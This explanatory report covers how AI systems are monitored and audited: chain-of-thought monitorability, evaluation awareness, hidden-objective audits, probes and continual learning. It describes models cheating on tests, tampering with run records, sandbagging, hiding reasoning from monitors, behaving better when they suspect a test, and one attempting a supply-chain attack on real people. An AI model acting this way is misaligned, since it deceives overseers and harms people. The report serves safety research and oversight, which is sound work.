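The hint experiments test whether written reasoning is a faithful explanation, which is what a rejected applicant needs. A developer watching for dangerous behaviour needs only a sign of it. If a coding agent told to repair a program writes that it will change the failing test instead, a monitor can stop it, even if the text doesn't explain why the agent chose to cheat.

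Researchers call this property monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, using its actions, outputs and other evidence. In practice, written reasoning is monitorable if a monitor that reads it can predict or detect a particular behaviour. The text therefore supports the argument for logs, because it can help a reader recognise a fault (L4) even when it fails as an explanation.

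*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, scores monitorability by multiplying the share of misbehaving runs that a monitor flags by the share of sound runs it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25. The hypothetical reviewer who flagged 80% of faulty runs and 5% of sound ones would score 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. That is a good score, but only 1.6% of that reviewer's flags were right, so a high monitorability score doesn't mean that a company can handle the alerts.

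The paper found that monitors did better by this score with the reasoning than with the agents' actions alone. Leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

Korbak and colleagues, a group of about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argue on similar grounds that written reasoning is worth reading despite its omissions. When models exploit flaws in their training or follow instructions planted on a web page, they often write that they are doing so. The researchers also point out that hint experiments mostly use simple questions. A model can follow a hint without writing about it, but planning sabotage and avoiding detection would probably take so much reasoning that some of it would have to appear in the text.

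This argument is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the hint experiments that a model's written reasoning is useless. But it assumes that the most serious harms require long reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues call an open question. An agent that already has access to a company's bank account, for example, could do serious damage with a single careless transfer. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring only as an addition to other safety measures, and warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

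*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in if it had been running at the time. OpenAI made this judgement about its own system after the event, but it fits METR's finding that the agents wrote down their reasons for joining the attack.

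### Models are getting harder to monitor

Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that written reasoning offers a fragile opportunity to monitor AI systems, and the evidence since then mostly supports them. Researchers track how well models can solve hard problems without writing out the steps and how well they can control what the written steps contain. Either ability could make written reasoning less useful.

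Early results on whether models can control their written reasoning were reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to write it only in lower-case letters. The leading models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction, but still did not follow it.

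AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

The largest change was in unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The previous best among the models AISI tested was about 6 minutes. Ward, Gould and Woodruff had found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of tasks that models can complete this way doubles roughly every year. At that rate,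 going from 6 minutes to 40 would take nearly three years. Astra appears to have jumped ahead of that trend, though the two studies may not measure task length in the same way.

AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models omit content in ordinary use.

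OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that models reason better without text when pre-training gives them lower perplexity, meaning that they predict unseen text more accurately. Since better prediction is the main aim of pre-training, ordinary progress makes the written steps less necessary. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link and asks all the leading developers to publish their own figures.

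Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that Astra is a "looped transformer", a design that sends information through the same layers several times before producing a token. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. In the earlier example, five passes through 100 layers would let a network finish all 500 steps without writing anything.

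Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desirable outputs, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. In OpenAI's March tests, however, reinforcement learning had reduced this control more than tenfold in a small open model. The effect evidently depends on the details of training, so developers have to measure it for each new model.

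Both abilities are only indirect measures of monitorability, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A model that can write in lower-case letters on request, for example, may not tend to hide anything. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control over reasoning with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depends on the tests used to measure each.

However, more direct tests also suggest that Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI means that the reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves, according to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, but that the reasoning is still legible and informative.

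Monitoring still works. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to tamper with their own run records, and that their written reasoning remained transparent when they did. In those cases the reasoning was more trustworthy than the records. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

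### Why developers avoid rewarding good-looking reasoning

When a developer finds a model writing about cheating in its reasoning, penalising that reasoning in training can make the problem worse. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a software test. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, so it earns 0.3 points on average, while cheating always passes. The developer then deducts 1 point whenever the reasoning mentions cheating.

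| What the model does | Average reward before the penalty | Average reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats, and the reasoning mentions it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats, and the reasoning does not mention it | 1 | 1 |

Hiding the cheating brings no advantage until the penalty is introduced. Cheating without mentioning it then earns the highest reward, so training favours it. The developer would see fewer suspicious passages and might conclude that the model had improved. To make honesty advantageous, the developer has to stop rewarding the cheating itself, for example by fixing the test.

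Training can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also change its written reasoning. People who rate answers may see the reasoning and prefer the kind that reads well. A penalty for length can remove steps that a monitor would have needed. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also describes accidental pressure, such as when the reasoning leaks into the material that the grader sees.

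OpenAI has committed not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. Since GPT-5.4 Thinking, it has also committed to reporting monitorability and control over reasoning in its system cards. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer whose model becomes less monitorable during training could go back to an earlier checkpoint.

This policy conflicts with some kinds of transparency. If companies showed the raw reasoning to every user, they would come under pressure to train it to be inoffensive, which could make it less informative. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation either way. Qualified auditors could read the raw text without creating the same pressure, as long as nobody used their complaints to train the model.

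Leaving the reasoning completely alone may also have a cost. Korbak and colleagues think that some training on the reasoning could make models behave better, and that an unconditional ban might rule out useful safety methods. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe one candidate. Their method rewards reasoning C for being informative about the model's own output O, measured by their mutual information:

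I(C; O) = H(O) − H(O | C)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(O | C) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The method uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and also helped with models they had not altered this way.

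But reasoning can be informative about an output without being faithful. In the hint experiment, reasoning that supports option C on chemical grounds predicts the answer C perfectly, even if the model chose C because of the professor. The method may therefore help a monitor more than a person who wants to know why a decision went against them.

Outsiders currently have limited ways to check how well any of this works. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five things: whether qualified third parties can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor, and how much the reasoning adds to watching actions alone. Their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that each item had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five. They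 hope disclosure will embarrass companies that let monitorability decline. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra drew heavy criticism, but the company released the model anyway.

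## What testing and inspecting a learned model can establish

Logs and written reasoning are evidence of what a model did on particular occasions. To predict what it will do in new cases, an auditor has to examine the model itself, either by testing it many times or by studying its weights and internal activity. Both methods can find faults, but showing that no serious fault remains is much harder.

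### What a clean test proves

The 3/n bound on a system's failure rate follows from a short calculation. Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and the model passes all of them. If p is the chance that it fails any one trial, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make such a clean result very unlikely, so the tester can rule out large values. The usual cut-off is the value of p at which a clean result has only a 5% chance:

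(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean trials, the bound on the failure rate is 0.0003, or 0.03%. A model that people use 100 million times a day could fail 30,000 times a day or never fail, and either would be consistent with the test result. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the tester would need 300 million clean trials.

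Whether 30,000 failures a day are acceptable depends on how serious each failure is. A company can probably tolerate that many clumsy translations, but not that many cases of an agent deleting a customer's files.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere.

### Whether tests resemble real use

Some faults appear only in rare circumstances. A model might give dangerous advice whenever a request contains a certain phrase, which occurs once in 50,000 requests. A tester who draws 10,000 trials at random from real requests has about an 18% chance of including the phrase, so the test will probably miss the fault. At 100 million requests a day, the model would give the dangerous advice about 2,000 times a day. The bound of 0.03% would still be correct, since the failure rate is 0.002%.

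The bound doesn't apply to real use if the tester writes the trials instead of sampling them, because nobody knows how often the phrase would appear in invented requests. It also gives no protection against attackers, who search for inputs that make the model fail and then use them repeatedly.

Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying conversations that real users had with an earlier model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a newsletter issue that summarises research, reports that this measures misbehaviour more accurately. But old conversations can't cover uses that people haven't thought of yet.

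An unrealistic test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did better in real use than in comparable safety tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was measuring.

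### Models that suspect a test

Models now often recognise when they are being tested, which casts doubt on the assumption that they behave the same way in tests and in use. 凤凰网科技 reported in December 2026 that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its intended goals.

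This figure doesn't by itself show that the model behaves differently in tests. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and a model that believes it may still act as it would anywhere else. All the runs were also tests, so the figure doesn't show how often the model suspects a test in ordinary work. If it also suspected a test in 96% of real tasks, it would behave well in nearly all of them even if it behaved well only when it suspected a test.

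To find out whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters, researchers have to change what the model believes while keeping the task the same. When Hsu and Arnesen told an agent that it was in an evaluation, its performance did not change significantly. Telling it the test's correct objective or a wrong one changed its results substantially, in opposite directions. On this evidence, a model's guess about what the testers want matters more than knowing that it is being tested.

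A small experiment on a newer model gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so peralice calls the results very tentative.

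If recognising a test reduced a model's failures by the same factor in general, an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate in tests would correspond to about 0.15% in use, or nearly 150,000 failures a day instead of 30,000. In the worst case, a model breaks a rule only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, and a clean result then gives no evidence about whether it follows that rule in use. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, warns that a model that can deceive and recognise tests might appear harmless during evaluation and act differently after release.

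Even if a model never mentions being tested, testers can't rule out that it recognizes tests. In their *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 was less likely to bring up being tested without prompting, but could still tell tests from real use.

Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even if the model thinks the situation is artificial. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which spreads through software that other people install, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations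 where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model writes about simulations.

### Black-box, white-box and documentary access

Auditors can learn more about a model through better tests or through access to more than its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of access, including access to documents and data, which it calls "outside-the-box".

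| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | The cause of a failure; the model's behaviour without the product's filters |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Most of the internal activity |
| White-box | Inspect all weights and internal activity, run stronger attacks, train the model further | The data and decisions that produced the model |
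| Outside-the-box | Read code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests | The model's behaviour, unless the auditor can also run it |

Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. A failed test proves that a fault exists, but a system can pass every test and still have faults. The auditor's choice of questions also biases the result. A developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

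White-box access makes it easier to search for failures. For a model that classifies images, software can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the output, then adjust the pixels to make a mistake more likely. This is harder for language models because words can't change by tiny amounts, but similar calculations can suggest which words to replace. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to try. Prompts developed on one model can also work on others. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open-weight model.

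Documents and data can reveal problems that nobody would find by questioning the model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual content, including material related to child abuse, that others had overlooked. An auditor who knows which tests the developer has already run can also run different ones.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system under audit, works for any kind of model, and produces results that the paper says are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. That guarantee assumes that the model doesn't behave differently in tests, an assumption that was easier to accept in 2024 than it is now. But documents and internal measurements also have a weakness, because an auditor who has only those must infer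 what the system will do.

Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests remotely without being able to copy the weights, or having them work on the developer's premises, as METR's team at Anthropic now does. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects nuclear facilities on site. Without some arrangement of this kind, auditors cannot reach the higher assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

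### Training a model to expose a hidden behaviour

Besides asking a model questions, an auditor can train it a little further and see what it learns easily. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) developed a version of this test for behaviours that appear only in circumstances the auditor doesn't know about.

The researchers started with five pairs of small language models. In each pair, only one model had a hidden fault. For example, one model left out warnings about obvious dangers, but only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. Its partner always gave the warnings. They tried ten techniques for drawing out the faults, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, and collected 100 responses per technique from each model. The faulty models and their partners showed the bad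 behaviour at indistinguishable rates.

The researchers then trained both models in each pair on blatant examples of the fault, but let only a small random fraction of the trainable weights change. When that fraction was 5%, the model that already had the fault learned to show it everywhere faster than its partner in all five pairs. An auditor can run this test without knowing what triggers the fault.

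To compare different behaviours, Kane and colleagues calculate

R = (score after training a fraction of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that made it do so. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the same search had not found in the model.

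The method works only if the right fraction of the model's weights can change during training. If too few can, the model learns nothing, and if all of them can, a model without the fault learns it about as well as one that already has it. The auditor also has to guess roughly what the fault is, because the training examples must show it or something related. The researchers haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit, so it is unclear how much it would add.

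### Audits with a known answer

When an audit finds nothing, the auditor doesn't know whether the model is sound or the methods are too weak. Researchers can test the methods by hiding a fault in a model and asking others to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave this task to four teams. One group of researchers had trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. If a reward model gives higher scores to long answers, for instance, a language model could learn to pad its answers instead of improving them.

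Four teams tried to identify a model's objective without being told what it was. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their methods included testing the model's behaviour, inspecting the network with specialised tools and analysing training data. Three teams identified the objective, relying heavily on samples of the training data. The fourth team had no samples and failed.

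This supports the case for documentary access. Training data can contain evidence of what the training encouraged, even if the model has learned not to reveal it. But four teams are a small sample, and the researchers had planted one definite objective for them to find. An ordinary model may have learned many behaviors that nobody intended, with no clear trace in the data.

UK AISI ran a similar exercise on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It compared ten detection methods and published the results in December 2025. Black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

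### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing and gave one of them the model from Marks and colleagues' study. According to *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, a single investigation found the root cause of the problem 10–13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reported that another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

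*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger collection for such experiments. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. There are four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

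An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end it could submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words another model had supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages in which the target wrote the user's side | 53.2% |
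| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text by the target | 58.0% |

The three best tools all use a second model to write a wide range of prompts for the target. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than chat alone. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have had the target continue plain text, it never used that option.

One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and honest feedback to everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, because it had no reason to pretend to work at Anthropic. When the target had to write the user's messages, the target invented users who said they worked there. This prompted the agent to compare how the target treated people from different companies, and it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

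The success rates depended greatly on how the researchers had made the target model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type a dangerous commercial model would resemble.

Real audits would probably be harder in some ways. The agent in these experiments knew there was something to find, and a company auditing its own product can't count one right guess in ten as a success. Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that behaviours added by brief extra training are easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model working under a tight limit, so a stronger auditor might do better.

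Automated auditors seem more useful for obvious faults. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The experiment suggests that Anthropic's audits would catch a model that sabotaged its work openly, but it doesn't test whether they would catch one that hid its sabotage, because none of the three was trained to do that.

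### Looking for concepts inside the network

White-box auditors can also try to find out what a model represents internally. While a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Call this list a. Researchers gather texts in which a concept is present and others in which it is absent, record a for each, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. A basic probe calculates

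score = w·a + b

where w holds one weight for each number in a, and b is a constant. If the probe also works on new texts, the network's activity contains information about the concept.

Casper and colleagues illustrate how this might help with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor worried that a model adjusts its answers to the user's politics could compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but would only have examples. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt to them.

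The opposite result is harder to interpret, because a model may represent a user's politics without using that information in its answer. To check whether it does use it, researchers can add a multiple of w to the activity or subtract one, which is called steering, and see whether the answer changes.

A probe finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for. To search more widely, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a from a large set of standard patterns d₁, d₂, …:

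a = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + r

The number fᵢ measures how strongly pattern i is present. Nearly all of these numbers are zero for any one token, so a person or another AI model can look at the few that are not and work out what each pattern means by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The remainder r is whatever the patterns do not capture.

Finding one worrying concept this way does not rule out others. Another concept may be part of the remainder, or spread over several patterns that look unrelated. It may not have been active in any of the texts the researchers used, just as a test can miss a rare trigger. Many patterns have no clear meaning, so someone inspecting them may overlook an important one. When a probe finds nothing, a more complicated classifier might still have found the concept.

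With extra training, some models can also be prompted to evade probes they have never encountered, according to research described in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025*.

In AuditBench, white-box tools helped the agent with some targets and hindered it with others. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. On one version, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which had picked out patterns related to government and regulation. With either of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder picked out patterns about test inputs and outputs, but the agent didn't recognise their significance. On the models with the stronger training against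 confessing, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

Anthropic has used readings of its models' internals to study whether awareness of being tested affects their choices. In 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found readings that connected this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. This measure is more informative than a count of how often a model mentions tests, but it does not show whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the finding and criticises Anthropic for publishing little or nothing about that effect.

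*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can in some cases plant behaviour that no practical test will detect. The theorem doesn't imply that accidental faults from ordinary training are undetectable. It matters most when an auditor cannot trust the developer, or when a company builds its product on a model from an unknown source.

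### Which methods may last

*Loss of Oversight*, which AISI published in May 2026, examines how well methods like these will work on future systems. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate, and concludes that current methods depend on features of today's models that are likely to disappear unless developers act.

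According to the report, written reasoning is the most informative source of evidence at present, but it faces significant pressures that could make it less informative. Models are also learning to recognise tests, which makes the tests less useful and already threatens the validity of some audits. A third risk is that future systems might store their memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their weights between conversations, whereas today's systems mostly keep memories as text that people can read.

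Monitoring a system's actions should remain possible whatever happens to its reasoning, so the report presents it as a minimum that isn't sufficient on its own. Monitoring works best when harmful actions are obviously harmful. The experts disagreed about whether watching actions and blocking suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm.

Inspecting a model's internal activity is a promising fallback, but it cannot yet replace ordinary tests. Developers have started to use simple probes in some products, while the more advanced tools are too immature for most safety-critical work. Many of the experts thought that training models to be honest about their own behaviour could eventually become a central method. They disagreed about whether that honesty would carry over from training to real use, a difficulty that also affects ordinary tests.

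These are forecasts based on expert judgement, and the experts did not all agree. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. The lead author, Taylor, personally considers current oversight "not great, not terrible" and thinks auditors can usually find a hidden goal that the model knows it has. AuditBench's results are less encouraging, since its best tool failed in 42% of runs on models that had readily confessed before the researchers trained them not to. Taylor thinks faults that a model doesn't know it has are usually much harder to catch.

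The report recommends that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so they can still serve as independent checks. It also recommends that developers state which properties of a model their safety claims rely on and forecast whether those properties will last, because a safety argument could otherwise stop being valid without anyone noticing.

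## Continual learning as a way to correct faults

Testing before release misses some faults, and supporters of continual learning hope to repair them once the system is in use. This requires the developer to notice the fault (C1), the learning signal to track what people want (C2), and the update to remove the fault (C3) without harmful side effects (C4), such as weakening the model's safety training. How easily a system meets these conditions depends partly on what changes when it learns.

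### Four ways of learning after release

In periodic retraining, a developer collects feedback for weeks or months, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. OpenAI updated the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model this way five times in about a year. Some developers update their models' weights much more often, using data from the last few hours of use.

Other systems learn without changing their weights. Chatbots may store notes for later conversations, and coding agents often read a file of instructions at the start of each job. A model can also learn within one conversation, for example by picking up a new notation from a few examples. Samuel Knoche notes in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that a model may be able to process as much text at once as a 300-page book. But without stored notes, the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends.

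| Form | What changes | Who can read the change | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | The weights, every few weeks or months | Nobody directly, though testers can compare the two versions | Until later training alters it |
| Frequent updates from use | The weights, up to several times a day | Nobody directly, and testers have only hours to compare versions | Until later training alters it |
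| Stored text memories | Notes kept outside the model | Anyone with access to the notes | Until somebody deletes or rewrites them |
| Learning within one conversation | The text that the model is processing | Anyone with access to the full text | Until the conversation ends |

Text is much easier to correct than weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Knoche suspects, however, that models mostly use text to recombine ideas they already represent, and that forming new abstractions may require new weights.

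Some methods change only a small set of weights. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models by adding small trainable layers to a frozen model. Titans, a Google research design, has a memory module that changes its own weights as it processes text, mostly when the text is surprising. Its largest published test used a model with 760 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

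Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. A model can improve this way without new weights, since notes can carry lessons from one game to the next.

### One update in symbols and words

Developers who update weights from use often do so by reinforcement learning. Let θ be the model's weights, s the situation it is in, a its response and r the reward for that response. The model gives response a with probability π(a | s), which depends on θ. A simple update is

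θ_new = θ + η × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the gradient, a list of numbers that measure how much a small increase in each weight would raise the logarithm of the response's probability. The step size η controls how far the weights move. After a positive reward, the weights move to make the response more likely, and after a negative one they move the other way. In practice, developers average this calculation over many responses.

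The company Cursor uses a method of this kind for Tab, a model that suggests changes while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

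0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours making a suggestion only when users would accept it more than 25% of the time.

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and makes a suggestion with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If θ starts at 0, q is 50% and the gradient of log q is 1 − q = 0.5. With a step size of 1, one rejection changes θ by −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125, which lowers q to about 47%. One acceptance instead changes θ by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, which raises q to about 59%.

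The number r is the only information in this calculation about what people want. If a poor response earns a high reward, the update makes it more likely, just as it would a good one, so C2 depends on how the developer calculates r.

Cursor releases new versions so often because the formula gives the right direction on average only if the responses came from the version of the model that Cursor is about to update. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect fresh responses. This took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, which handled more than 400 million requests a day.

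The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and were interrupted less often.

### The safety case for learning after release

A frozen model gets more things wrong as the world changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant trained in January that has no information about software libraries released in March. It also repeats a mistake even after its user has corrected it a hundred times. Outdated knowledge can be dangerous, for example if the assistant keeps recommending a library after researchers have found a security hole in it.

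Web search can give a model new facts, but it is less helpful for correcting recurring mistakes. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes companies that patch the model's instructions after each mistake and later see the same kind of mistake return. A system corrected this way is often no better after 500 days than it was on the first day.

A fault also does more damage the longer it stays in use. The model discussed earlier gives dangerous advice about 2,000 times a day when a request contains a certain phrase. If its developer notices the fault at once but the next version is 90 days away, the model will give that advice another 180,000 times, compared with about 420 if the developer can repair the fault in five hours. The developer could block the phrase while waiting for the next version, but other wording might still trigger the fault.

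Learning from real use also avoids some of the problems with tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also receive rewards based on what it does outside tests.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of the 2026 sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, mainly covers risks but also lists several safety benefits. If an agent stores its memories in ordinary language, overseers can inspect what it has learned over months as well as its current reasoning and actions. For example, if an agent that pays invoices saved a note that nobody checks payments below €500, a reviewer could find the note before the agent exploited the gap. Even memories stored as numbers might be easier to interpret than the rest of a network if each one corresponds to a particular text.

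The post also lists faster retraining as a benefit. When an agent misapplies what it has learned to a new situation, its developer could quickly train it to handle such situations properly. This might be more robust than changing its instructions, the usual remedy. Better memory could also improve an agent's explanations. Some systems delete a model's reasoning after each answer, so a model asked to explain an earlier decision may lack the relevant context. An honest agent with a detailed memory of its actions would not have this problem. Another benefit the post lists is automating safety research.

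A single system may not provide all these benefits. Overseers benefit most from memories they can read, but retraining changes a model's weights, which they cannot read. According to the post, a method that works for teaching an agent new skills after release may not work for teaching it to behave well.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Cursor described how it updates Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands for programmers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well, but that the programmer is much harder to simulate. Cursor therefore trains Composer on its work with real users, in a repeating cycle:

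1. Programmers use the current checkpoint, and Cursor records how they respond.
2. Cursor's software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training program uses the rewards to adjust all the weights, which produces a new checkpoint.
4. Cursor runs a set of tests to check that the new checkpoint is not significantly worse than the old one.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

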